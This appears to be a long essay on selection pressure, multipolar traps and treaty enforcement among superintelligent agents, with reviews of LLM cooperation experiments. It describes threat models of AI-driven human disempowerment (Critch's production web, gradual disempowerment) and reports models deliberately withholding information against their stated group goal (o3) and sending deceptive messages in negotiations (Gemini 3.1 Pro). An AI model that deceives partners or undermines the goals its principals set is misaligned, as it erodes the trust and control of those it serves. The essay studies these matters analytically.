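Suppose superintelligent agents find a better outcome, bind themselves to it and settle on a single treaty that limits how fast anyone may build robots. A treaty that lasted only a decade would postpone the dilemma without ending it. To end it, the treaty must still work after the parties have grown at different rates, new agents who never signed it have appeared, and its opponents have spent years looking for gaps.

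The main threat is selection pressure, the tendency of whatever grows or copies itself fastest to become most common, regardless of what anyone wants. This causes drift, and several writers think it will decide the long-run future unless something stops it. Their arguments differ on whether this outcome requires anyone to make a mistake.

### Competition as a filter

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander describes multipolar traps, competitions in which anyone can get ahead by sacrificing something else of value. Once one competitor does so, the others must follow or fall behind, and eventually nobody has the thing they sacrificed. In one example, rats on an island have time to make art while food is plentiful. Once they have filled the island, the rats that give up art to look for food leave more descendants, until no rat makes art.

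A rat that foresaw all this would be no better off, because if it kept making art it would still leave fewer descendants. The rats need a limit on births that they can enforce. Alexander lists coordination among the things that restrain such traps, along with spare resources and physical limits on what competitors can sacrifice, but expects technology to weaken all of them. For example, employers can't make people work around the clock, because people have to sleep, but machines don't.

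The economist Robin Hanson has studied competition among minds that can be copied, most fully in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about software emulations of human brains. Suppose a mind can earn 100 a day and the computer that runs it costs 10 a day. Copying is profitable, and as the copies compete for work, wages fall towards 10. This can happen even if most minds don't want it. If 999 out of 1,000 refuse to copy themselves once wages drop below 50, copies of the one that accepts any wage above its costs will outnumber them after ten doublings. The copies need not be foolish, since they may reasonably prefer a life on 10 a day to not existing. However intelligent the other 999 are, they will become a tiny minority unless they can limit copying.

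In a 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom imagines agents who buy more and more of their mental functions from specialised modules, until the economy is efficient but nobody in it is conscious. In a second scenario, agents give up play, humour and art because these no longer help them compete. In the first scenario, agents may not realise that they are outsourcing their own consciousness, a mistake that superintelligent agents might avoid. But even if no agent makes that mistake, any that don't care about being conscious and save money by giving it up will outgrow those that do care.

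The AI researcher Andrew Critch makes the most direct case that it hardly matters who the agents are. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. For example, when a group walks to a restaurant, it makes little difference who walks in front, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up.

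Critch's main example is a "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with each other. Companies automate their managers first in one version and their engineers first in another. In a third, banks automate themselves to keep up, and countries with strict rules relax them or lose importance. All the versions end with the companies using up farmland, water and oxygen that people need to survive. Critch describes the competitive pressure as a control loop, like a thermostat, because it removes slow methods of production wherever they appear. Reforming one company therefore achieves little, but reducing the pressure on all of them might work.

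A process can depend on what its agents are able to do even if it doesn't depend on which agents carry it out. The walkers will go somewhere else if somebody persuades the whole group, which Critch notes can be easier than persuading one person to leave it. In the comments on the post, Critch agrees that the production web is a bargaining failure, because every board of directors wishes the others would stop giving their AIs more autonomy. Superintelligent agents would escape this failure if they could make and enforce the agreement that the boards couldn't.

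Paul Christiano objected in the same discussion that the story also depends on the AIs being badly aligned. An AI that served its shareholders would build factories as fast as any other, but it would eventually use the proceeds for their benefit. Competition rewards companies for producing, whether or not they value production for its own sake. Critch replied that boards would let their AIs consult them less and less often to keep up with competitors, and would lose a little control each time. Superintelligent agents that replaced the boards and acted for themselves would mostly avoid this problem, though they might have a milder version of it with their own subordinates.

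*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through steady AI progress, without a sudden leap or an openly hostile AI. These systems have served people partly because they depended on people's work, taxes and military service. Even intelligent agents could lose influence this way if they became dispensable. Superintelligent agents that do all the work would not be dispensable at first, but they could become so if better agents came along. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that technological progress continues without interruption. If progress levels off, the agents in charge then have less reason to fear their successors.

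### How quickly a small cost adds up

These arguments are all about the eventual outcome, and a simple calculation shows how long it might take to get there. Suppose two lineages of robots start out equal. One doubles every year. The other uses a little of its resources on something it values, such as cathedrals, and multiplies by 1.98. After t years, the second lineage's share of all robots is 1 / (1 + (2/1.98)ᵗ). The table shows this share and what it would be if building cathedrals slowed growth by more or less.

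| Second lineage multiplies each year by | Share after 50 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 1.98 | 38% | 27% | 0.004% |
| 1.998 | 49% | 48% | 27% |

The share depends almost entirely on the size of the disadvantage multiplied by how long it lasts. A 1% disadvantage over 100 years has the same effect as a 0.1% disadvantage over 1,000 years. Selection would reduce the share to almost nothing if open growth continued long enough, but it may not continue that long.

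Nothing can double every year for 1,000 years, because it would multiply by about 10³⁰¹, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Growth within the solar system would reach its limit much sooner. In L Rudolf L's scenario, robots do the work of about 4.5 trillion people by 2040. If replacing each person takes 100 kilograms of robot, and the total mass then doubles every year, the robots will weigh as much as all the planets after about 42 years. The lineage that builds cathedrals would still have 40% of the robots. If the robots doubled every week, they would reach that mass in less than a year, but each lineage's share would be the same, because the shares depend on the number of doublings.

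Expansion beyond the solar system would be slower, since nothing travels faster than light. A civilisation that spreads in all directions at a constant speed fills a volume that grows with the cube of time, which soon falls far behind exponential growth. There would be a race for the frontier, but not thousands more doublings.

These figures assume that each lineage keeps what it has. If the faster lineage can attack once it has 60% of the robots, the slower one may lose its 40% in a day.

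### What it costs to keep one's values

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that a civilisation could keep its values in a race to expand at almost no disadvantage. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start colonising the universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts' strategy until they reach the most distant galaxies within range, and only then start creating happy lives.

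Their probes have to carry instructions for that last step, but each probe already needs an AI, star charts and a vast store of technical knowledge. The instructions might add one part in a billion to this data, which weighs little compared with the engines, fuel and shielding. Shulman suggests that the instructions might slow the probe by a trillionth. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, which would matter less than random differences in the distances between stars.

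The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race has an end. If it didn't, even that tiny handicap would eventually be decisive. As the end approaches, less unclaimed territory remains, and the Eudaimonians can stop burning resources for extra speed. By contrast, Hanson's earlier work on space colonisation described competitors who burn up the "cosmic commons" to get ahead.

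Hanson replied that Shulman's strategy could work but requires a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that building self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. In a separate exchange, Christiano argued more generally that selection favours agents that want resources and are willing to wait, but has little effect on what they want the resources for. Patient agents with many different long-term aims could therefore all survive the competition.

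Replacing humans with superintelligent agents should therefore help here, if the agents are better at planning ahead and keeping to a plan. But people alive now can't wait until the end of the race for food and air. In the long run, an agent could leave Earth alone and give up very little, because Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light and the agent could collect the rest.

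In the early years, before industry has moved into space, nearly all the resources anyone has are on Earth. Suppose one power reserves so much land for people that its robots multiply by 1.5 each year while a rival's double. If the two start equal, the first power's share of their combined robots falls to about 5% in ten years. Critch made a similar argument in reply to the claim that keeping human values takes few resources. Critch agreed that supporting humans takes few resources in the long run, but argued that powers willing to ignore human values could win the early scramble. An agreement may therefore matter most in the first few years, when restraint puts a power at a large disadvantage and there has been little time to negotiate.

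Settlers may also be unable to hold what they settle. One critic of Shulman's argument pointed out that agents can also spread by conquest, or by changing others from within. If the Eudaimonians have to use all their resources for defence, they will have none left for happy lives. Shulman thinks the great distances between stars favour defenders, and that settlers under threat could at least use their resources quickly. They could not then make the resources last for trillions of years, but the Locusts would have less to conquer.

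### Copying without mutation

Evolution in animals depends on copying errors, some of which help the animal reproduce. If every new probe carried slightly altered instructions, some Eudaimonians would eventually turn into Locusts by accident and outgrow the rest. Computers can prevent this by comparing several copies of the same file and correcting any differences.

Suppose a mind is stored as a file of 10¹⁵ bits, and each bit has a one in a million chance of changing before the next check. The file would then have about a billion errors. If there are nine copies and the majority decides each bit, an error gets through only when at least five copies are wrong in the same place. If errors are independent, the chance that any error gets through in the whole file is about one in 8 trillion. Engineers use error-correcting codes that need much less storage than nine full copies.

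Perfect copying preserves an AI's goals only if they stay the same while the AI is running. An AI that learns from experience may come to understand its goals differently, even if its original file is intact. Superintelligent agents would also encounter others like them that want to change their minds. A lineage of copies that never changes can't improve its factories, so it has to separate what it wants to keep from what it wants to update.

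Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve detailed values for a very long time, and to build institutions that competently pursue them for millions or even trillions of years. Human institutions change partly because their leaders die and their successors want something else. An institution run by AIs could keep its original minds in storage. If the working AIs disagreed about what a rule meant, they could restart an early copy and ask it. They could also reset any AI whose goals had shifted, and test each other in simulated situations before handing over anything important.

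This is a strong reply to the claim that every agreement must decay. But the institution Finnveden and colleagues describe starts with the support of most of the world's economic and military power, and with the means to defend itself. An agreement that has already defeated or absorbed its rivals may last for a very long time, but this does not show that ten competing agents could keep a treaty going while each looks for an advantage.

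Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, which summarises a later paper, also lists developments that could have extremely persistent effects: institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first immortal beings. Its author is not very confident that these will happen. Several of them could preserve a bad arrangement as easily as a good one. If the powers settle space before they have agreed on anything, the division of territory may last as long as a treaty would have.

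### Whether smarter competitors leave less slack

Slack is how far an agent can depart from the most competitive strategy without losing its place. A reader commenting on L Rudolf L's scenario argued that there would be plenty of slack, because an actor has to replicate fast to keep up but doesn't have to be the fastest, and many different values are compatible with replicating fast. So competition to propagate, which supposedly determines the outcome, may leave room for agents with many different values.

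L Rudolf L called this a good point, but replied that more intelligence in the world should make competition tighter and leave less slack. Suppose two firms bid for the same contracts, and one spends 1% of its costs on cathedrals. If both often misjudge their costs by 10% or so, the firm building cathedrals still wins nearly half the contracts, because its rival makes errors too. If both become superintelligent and never misjudge anything, the firm building cathedrals is always 1% more expensive and loses every contract.

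The reader answered that keeping one's values takes such a small fraction of an AI economy's resources that even very harsh competition wouldn't erode them, especially with nearly error-free copying. Persuasion might become superhuman, but most persuaders would not be trying to spread a desire for pure expansion. And since news and probes travel no faster than light, a part of a civilisation that became a runaway replicator would have trouble spreading far.

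Which of them is right depends on what the agents are competing for. A disadvantage of one part in a billion makes no visible difference in a race to settle empty space, but in a perfect auction an agent with that disadvantage loses every contract to a rival without it. Agents keep some slack if they own things that others can't copy or take. A firm that owns the only suitable land for a power station can rent it out and spend the income on cathedrals, however efficient everyone else is. So an agreement can protect slack by protecting property, without forbidding competition.

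L Rudolf L could see arguments for a long-run future with no slack and for one with values locked in permanently. More intelligence might help bring about either.

### Holdouts and free riders

An agreement that only protects property has to stop theft and attack, while one that limits growth also has to stop anyone with a few robots from building more at home. Even a small failure can ruin a limit on growth. Suppose members of a treaty control 99% of all robots and let their total grow by 5% a year, while an outsider with the other 1% doubles its robots every year. The outsider catches up with the members combined in a little over seven years. If it starts with only a millionth of the total, it catches up in about 21 years.

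The members could agree to drop the limit as soon as anyone outside exceeds it. If they notice when the outsider has 1% and then grow just as fast, its share stays at 1%. This would deter an outsider that wants a larger share, but not one that only wants more robots. In that second case, the members would keep their share but lose the restraint they signed the treaty to get. To keep both, they would need to stop the outsider by persuasion, payment or force while they still outnumber it.

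It is also hard to decide how many signatures a treaty should need. Suppose ten agents would each gain 10 from it. If it takes effect only when all ten sign, the last one can refuse to sign unless the others hand over most of the 90 they stand to gain, so everyone has a reason to wait and be last. If eight signatures are enough, no single agent can block the treaty, but each would like to be one of the two who benefit without accepting its limits. The agents can reduce both problems by reserving some benefits for members. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts its parties' trade in those chemicals with countries that haven't joined.

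Members may also leave enforcement to each other. Contributing to enforcement is like putting a unit into the common pot. Everyone benefits, but in a large group the contributor gives up more than it gets back. Members could punish those who don't contribute, but punishing them also takes resources, so the same problem arises. Agents that can commit through readable programs could have their factories contribute a levy automatically, before anyone can withhold it. Without such commitments, enforcement is easier with only a few members.

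In the discussion of Critch's post, Shulman argued that a few great powers could manage this. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China accounted for roughly two thirds of the world economy in 2021 at market exchange rates, and a larger share of its AI and computing industries. They could sacrifice a lot for safety and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. With truthful AI advisers, their leaders would also know if they were heading for destruction, and would have a strong personal motive to avoid it. Shulman added that this could change if AI let tiny firms and countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them. In that case, a treaty between two superpowers would not stop anyone else with a laboratory from building a decisive weapon.

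### Newcomers who never signed

Even if every existing agent signs, new ones will appear. Many will be copies or creations of members, and a treaty can deal with these by making each member responsible for whatever it builds. It could, for example, restrict powerful AIs to registered hardware, or require every new agent to accept the treaty before it gets access to a factory. Holding members responsible is difficult, because a creator can design an agent that finds a gap in the rules, then truthfully deny having given it forbidden instructions.

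An agreement may also fail because a probe that left before it was signed is too far away to stop. Suppose a probe leaves the solar system at 99% of the speed of light one year before the agents sign a treaty against unlimited expansion. A pursuer that leaves at the signing and travels at 99.9% of the speed of light needs about 110 years to catch up, and by then the probe may have reached several stars and built copies of itself. If even one unregulated probe gets away, the treaty may apply only to the territory behind it. So the agents have good reason to agree before anyone leaves, even though they will know much less about what they are regulating.

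Other civilisations might also have developed without any contact with the members. Alexander suggests that a society that restrains competition at home will probably lose to unrestrained societies abroad, and concludes that humanity's best hope is a "Gardener" that optimises for human values everywhere. Shulman's argument allows a less drastic answer, because a society that keeps peace at home and still expands at nearly full speed need not fall behind, as long as its restraint takes few resources.

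### When enforcement amounts to a singleton

Two powers can protect a border without a higher authority if each can see what the other is doing and retaliate. This arrangement leaves the world multipolar, and either power can end it. It may last a long time if both grow at about the same rate, but it is vulnerable to the sudden shifts in power that make promises unreliable. It also does nothing to limit selection within each power's territory, where factions and copies may compete just as fiercely.

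A general limit on growth requires an authority that can inspect every member, including the strongest, and stop any group of members that might break away together. If nobody can resist this authority, it very nearly meets Bostrom's definition of a singleton, because it can prevent challenges to its supremacy and decides how much power everyone else can have. The members could run it by majority vote, and it might leave all other matters to them. Bostrom holds that certain fundamental coordination problems may be unsolvable with many independent agencies at the top level, and unlimited growth looks like one of them if members lose out by restraining themselves.

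In the 2004 essay, Bostrom suggests that a singleton would have to change which behaviour is rewarded. It could, for example, tax agents that only expand and subsidise those that spend part of their resources on art or happiness. In the example of the two lineages, taking about 1% of the faster lineage's robots every year would be enough. Both lineages would then multiply by 1.98 each year, and their shares would stay at 50% for as long as the tax continued.

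The members would also have to prevent selection from determining who controls the authority. If votes follow wealth and the tax fails for a century, the faster lineage will have 73% of the votes and can abolish the tax permanently. Giving every member one vote would prevent this, but an agent that can copy itself could then create as many voters as it needed. The treaty would have to define who counts as a separate voter, and each lineage would have a stake in that definition.

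## What experiments show about intelligence and cooperation

Nobody can yet run an experiment on superintelligent agents, but researchers have tested whether more intelligent people and more capable AI models cooperate better. The results seem to conflict, partly because groups miss shared gains for different reasons. The members may not see that they could all do better, they may see it but not want to do their part, or they may be willing to do their part only if they can count on the others. Greater intelligence should help most in the first case.

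### People in repeated games

*Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Garett Jones, 2008) compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at many universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100-point increase in their school's average score on the SAT, an American university entrance test. The result held up under several statistical checks. But schools with high scores may also differ from others in wealth or culture, which could explain some of the difference in cooperation.

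Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested the idea more directly. Students at the University of Warwick took an intelligence test and came back two days later to play with others who had similar scores. The researchers didn't tell them how the groups were formed. Each student played a series of repeated games, with a new anonymous partner for each one. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 48 points per round if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. After every round, the game had a 75% chance of continuing.

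At first, both kinds of group cooperated about equally often. As the session went on, the rate rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring groups but stayed around 40% in the lower-scoring ones. Both kinds of group gave similar answers when the researchers asked about their motives, so the lower-scoring players didn't seem to care less about cooperation. But they were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points and ruined a profitable relationship. Proto and colleagues compare this to failing to apply a rule one knows perfectly well. In a stag hunt, where nobody gains by abandoning a partner who cooperates, the two kinds of group did equally well.

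Repetition gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate. Suppose the other player cooperates until the first defection and never again. With a 75% chance of another round, a game lasts four rounds on average, so a player who always cooperates expects 192 points. One who always defects expects 125, with 50 in the first round and a total of 75 over the remaining rounds. In a game of only one round, defecting would earn 50 points instead of 48. So if intelligence mainly helps people see which choice earns more, more intelligent people should be more likely to cooperate in the repeated game and to defect in the single-round one.

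The laboratory study *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* found that more intelligent people are more likely to defect when they play only once. But this isn't true of every game that is played once. Proto and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which one player could send money to another, who could then send some back. People with higher test scores sent more, although a purely selfish player would have sent nothing.

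Even with repetition, intelligent players don't always reach the better outcome. When Proto and colleagues lowered the chance of another round to 50%, three of the four higher-scoring groups failed to build up cooperation. Mutual cooperation was still an equilibrium, since cooperating with a partner who cooperates until the first defection would have earned 96 points, compared with 75 for defecting. But a player who starts by cooperating loses 13 points if the partner defects every time. Starting with cooperation is therefore worth the risk only if the partner has at least a 38% chance of being the cooperative type, compared with 16% when the chance of another round is 75%.

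Knowing about a gap in intelligence can reduce trust. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell. The more intelligent players put less trust in partners of lower ability. In one version of a game where both players want to match but prefer different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome, and pairs coordinated less often. Equally intelligent agents would avoid this problem, but it might arise in a world with a clear leader.

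All these studies compare humans, mostly students, with one another. The lower-scoring groups lost much of the benefit of cooperation through mistakes that a superintelligent agent would almost never make. A government with a large staff may not make them often either. So the advantage that intelligence gave these students may stop growing well below superintelligence.

### AI agents that lose nothing by helping

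The students could gain a little by defecting, a temptation that Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. They ran ten agents on the same AI model for 20 rounds and told them to maximise the group's total revenue. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces of information from a pool of 100, which the agents held between them. A public list showed who had what. An agent lost nothing by asking for a piece or sending one, and it kept a copy of whatever it sent. It was therefore obvious that each agent should ask for everything it needed, send whatever others asked for and hand in each task as soon as it was ready. A simple program that did this completed about 204 tasks, which Yadav and colleagues treat as the optimum.

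OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the optimum, while its weaker relative o3-mini reached 50%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 79%. Across the eight models, the correlation between group performance and general capability was 0.16. If capability made no difference, a correlation at least this strong would still turn up 71% of the time (p = 0.71). But eight models are too few to rule out a strong relationship. A standard calculation gives a plausible range of about −0.6 to 0.8 for the true correlation.

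To find out why groups failed, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, a program sent all the requests and the agents only had to answer them. In the other, a program answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to make requests and submit their tasks. The table shows each group's output as a percentage of the optimum.

| Model | Ordinary game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
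|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The o3 agents could do the work, since they reached 95% when a program answered their requests, but they did badly when the outcome depended on their sharing information. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared well but was poor at asking for what it needed. Yadav and colleagues analysed 8,807 private notes that agents wrote before acting, and concluded that the failures to share were deliberate rather than misunderstandings. A small payment for each truthful answer helped the models that withheld information. Explicit instructions roughly doubled the output of models that had trouble carrying out the task.

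The results for o3-mini don't quite fit this explanation. In the ordinary game it answered about 95% of requests, but when a program made the requests, its output fell from 50% of the optimum to 17%. A model that was simply unwilling to share should have done badly in both versions. Perhaps the agents coped poorly with so many requests at once. If so, the test doesn't cleanly separate unwillingness from incompetence.

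All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones have superseded them. The experiment contains no dilemma, because no agent gains by withholding information. A superintelligent agent that wanted the group to succeed would share what it knew, so if it failed as o3 did, the cause would have to be its goals. The experiment does show that a model can be good at a task and still not pursue the shared goal its instructions describe. Developers can try to fix that with better training, but fixing it wouldn't end a multipolar dilemma.

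### Free-riding and overcrowding

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied a game in which agents do give something up to help others. It is a version of the common pot, with seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round an agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put in. The researchers multiply the contents by 1.6 and divide them equally, so if all seven agents share one pot, an agent gets back only 0.23 of each token it puts in. Agents also choose between two groups, each with its own pot. In one group, members can spend a token to take three tokens from another member or to give that member one.

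Four models without special training in step-by-step reasoning never free-rode, which the researchers defined as contributing five tokens or fewer. The best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, gave 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people gave in the experiment that inspired this one. OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, free-rode 51% and 69% of the time.

o1-mini behaved this way despite understanding the game. In one explanation of its choice, it wrote that the group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. It could have joined the group with sanctions, but did so only 28% of the time, compared with over 99% for Llama.

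Reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the difference in cooperation. When the researchers had o3-mini reason for longer, its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then to 12.6, though the last figure comes from a single run with a good deal of free-riding. There is also only one result for o1-preview, so it is just as uncertain. The researchers deliberately didn't tell the agents what goal to pursue, so part of the difference may come from the models' different assumptions about it. These models are long out of date, and later tests found that newer models often defect whether or not they reason first.

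Some problems require agents to do different things. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents each decided in every round whether to request a unit of a resource such as electricity. Only one or two units were available, and the agents couldn't communicate. An agent gained a point if it requested a unit and there was enough for everyone who asked, or if it didn't request one and the others overloaded the supply. Otherwise it lost a point. Larger models overloaded the supply 72.5% of the time and smaller ones 53.8%.

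Mori and Johnson compare these figures with agents that choose at random. If three agents share one unit and each requests it a third of the time, they overload the supply in only 26% of rounds. But the scoring doesn't encourage that much restraint. If each agent requests the unit half the time, the group overloads the supply in half of all rounds, yet no agent can gain by changing its strategy. Requesting is better when both others stay out, staying out is better when both others request, and each case occurs a quarter of the time. The smaller models therefore did about as well as competent selfish players might.

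The larger models did worse than that. Mori and Johnson attribute this to agents who reason in similar ways from the same history tending to make their requests at the same moment. That is plausible, but other settings also varied between runs, and some agents had instructions to be optimistic or contrarian. The larger models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much older GPT-4 Turbo, both since superseded. Superintelligent agents that could talk to each other could easily avoid this problem by taking turns.

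### Giving agents a way to bind each other

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to the multipolar dilemma than the other experiments because it kept the models and their goals the same and varied how the models could hold each other to cooperation. Six models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player common pot, and were each told to maximise their own points. In a single round with no way to hold each other to cooperation, all the modern models defected almost every time, and only the oldest, GPT-4o, often cooperated.

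The researchers then added one of four mechanisms:

- With repetition, the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- With reputation, players change partners every round but can see what the new partner did before.
- With a mediator, players can let a third party choose for them according to a published rule. For example, it might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone.
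- With a contract, players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

Like a fine on racing, a contract can remove the dilemma, but the payment goes to the other player. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If the contract makes a lone defector pay the other player 2, the defector ends with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

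The table shows the share of the possible gain from full cooperation that the models achieved. The middle column gives the result when all six models are equally common. The last column gives the result of a simulation in which models that scored well became more common.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 23% | not calculated |
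| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The same models that defected in a single round often cooperated when repetition, mediators or contracts made cooperation more rewarding. They mostly explained their choices in terms of their own interest, so they hadn't become kinder. Selection eliminated what little cooperation there was until the researchers introduced these mechanisms, after which it favoured the models that cooperated successfully. Selection pressure therefore doesn't always work against cooperation.

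Capability also helped. With mediators, the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash each got about 86% of the possible gain, while GPT-4o got 24%, partly because it often failed to delegate. But capability didn't make every mechanism work equally well. Reputation did little, even though players could see what their partners had done, and more information about past partners made it less effective. Tewolde and colleagues note that people in an earlier experiment tended to give more when third parties returned their help than when the same partner did.

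The agents chose their own mediators and contracts. Each agent proposed one, all of them voted on which proposals they found acceptable, and the researchers adopted the most popular, breaking ties at random. In most settings, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70% to 90% of the time. One good proposal was often enough, so the less capable models didn't all have to work out a solution.

Real powers would have to build much of what the researchers supplied. In the experiments, nobody could break a contract or bribe the mediator, and a vote spared the agents a long dispute over whose proposal to use. The gains were also unequal. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% of what it would have got from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of the four mechanisms can support cooperation in equilibrium, provided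 that players in games with future rounds care enough about them. But they note that everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium.

The exact percentages are already dated, since the newest models in this test, such as GPT-5.2, have successors. The contrast between mechanisms probably matters more, and it suggests that these agents defected in the single round because they had no way to rely on each other. Glass similarly argues, about the readable strategies in the dictator game, that defection against an opaque opponent may reflect what the agent can see as much as its disposition. A superintelligent agent in a game without such mechanisms would have the same reason to defect as GPT-5.2 did.

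### Copies that choose alike

Agents might be able to cooperate without a mechanism if they are copies of each other. In the robot race, each power gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose both powers use copies of the same AI, in exactly the same position. Whatever reasoning leads one copy to race will lead the other to race too, so the only possible results are 3 each and 1 each. Both copies should therefore hold back.

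An objection to cooperating is that one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, so each copy still does better by racing, whatever the other does. Philosophers disagree about which argument a rational agent should follow. Glass connects the case for cooperation with functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding for everyone who uses the same decision procedure.

The copies don't have to be perfect. Suppose an agent accepts the argument and thinks the other will make the same choice with probability q. Holding back is worth 3q on average and racing is worth q + 5(1 − q), so holding back is better if q is more than 5/7, or about 71%. Two copies with different memories might still meet that threshold, but two AIs from rival developers might not, however intelligent they are, because they may reason quite differently.

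*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models in games between copies. Each copy was told to maximise its own reward and knew that the other players ran the same model, but the copies played only once and couldn't communicate. Scores ran from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy. In some games, two copies can score above 0 just by settling on a better equilibrium. But in the prisoner's dilemma the only equilibrium is for both to defect, so a positive score there shows some cooperation.

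Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best joint outcome in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna did nearly as well in four, but scored only between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, the common pot and the game where players want to match but prefer different outcomes. The other eleven models were smaller, with weights anyone can download. Most scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma, and the larger of these models weren't consistently better.

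Being alike helped the smaller models when they had to make the same choice, but often hurt them when they had to make different ones. In a game where both players gain by choosing different actions, several of these models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result. Two copies that reason identically can't decide which of them should take which action. Any visible difference, such as a serial number, would solve this if they had agreed beforehand how to use it.

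Games with larger groups were even harder. Sinishaw and colleagues also ran games between two teams of two or three agents each. Almost every model scored below zero in almost every kind of game when agents had three actions to choose from. The researchers left Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna out of these games to save money, so the results don't show whether stronger models would have done better.

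The study also doesn't show how much of the cooperation came from reasoning about copies. Every model knew it was playing a copy, so some may have tended to cooperate regardless of their opponent. Tewolde and colleagues found near-universal defection in single rounds, which makes this less likely, but they used different models and prompts. Running the same model also doesn't guarantee cooperation, since the o3 agents that withheld information from each other were all copies.

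Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna are the newest models tested in any of these studies, and stronger ones have since appeared. If the stronger models reason more reliably about copies, copies may cooperate more with each other. That could help in a multipolar world if many actors use the same AI. Copies that serve rival owners can still make the same choice if their situations are symmetrical. But if one power has much more to gain from racing, its AI faces a different decision, and each copy's choice is weaker evidence about the other's.

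### Alliances and high prices

AI agents can also cooperate when their agreements aren't binding. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), four players fight over a map of 12 territories, each with a secret goal of controlling two particular regions. They can negotiate in private and send each other troops, but nothing forces them to keep their word. Forty people played 82 games against AI opponents, and the researchers then ran games between AIs from the same starting positions.

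The AI agents, drawn from six models, kept 70.2% of their agreements, and people kept 65.4%. The summary by O'Neill and colleagues describes people as significantly less reliable, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 77.7%, was clearly more reliable than the people. Yet, judging by its private reasoning, it also sent deceptive messages in 31% of its negotiations, compared with an average of 20% for the AI agents.

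Cooperation helped in this game. Agents that could negotiate won 22% of the time, compared with 12% for those that couldn't. Deception helped too, as instructions to deceive when necessary raised the figure to 33%. Only one player can win, so every alliance has to end before the game does, and a better chance for one player means a worse chance for the others. The experiment shows that models weaker than today's could already form useful alliances without enforcement. It can't show whether all the players would work together for a shared gain, because the game doesn't offer one.

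Sellers can gain by keeping prices high together. Suppose two shops compete for 100 customers a day, and each can charge a high price, with a profit of 10 per sale, or a low one, with a profit of 6. If both charge the same price, they split the customers and earn either 500 or 300 each. If only one charges the low price, it gets every customer and earns 600, and the other earns nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and if the shops compete for only one day, each should charge the low price.

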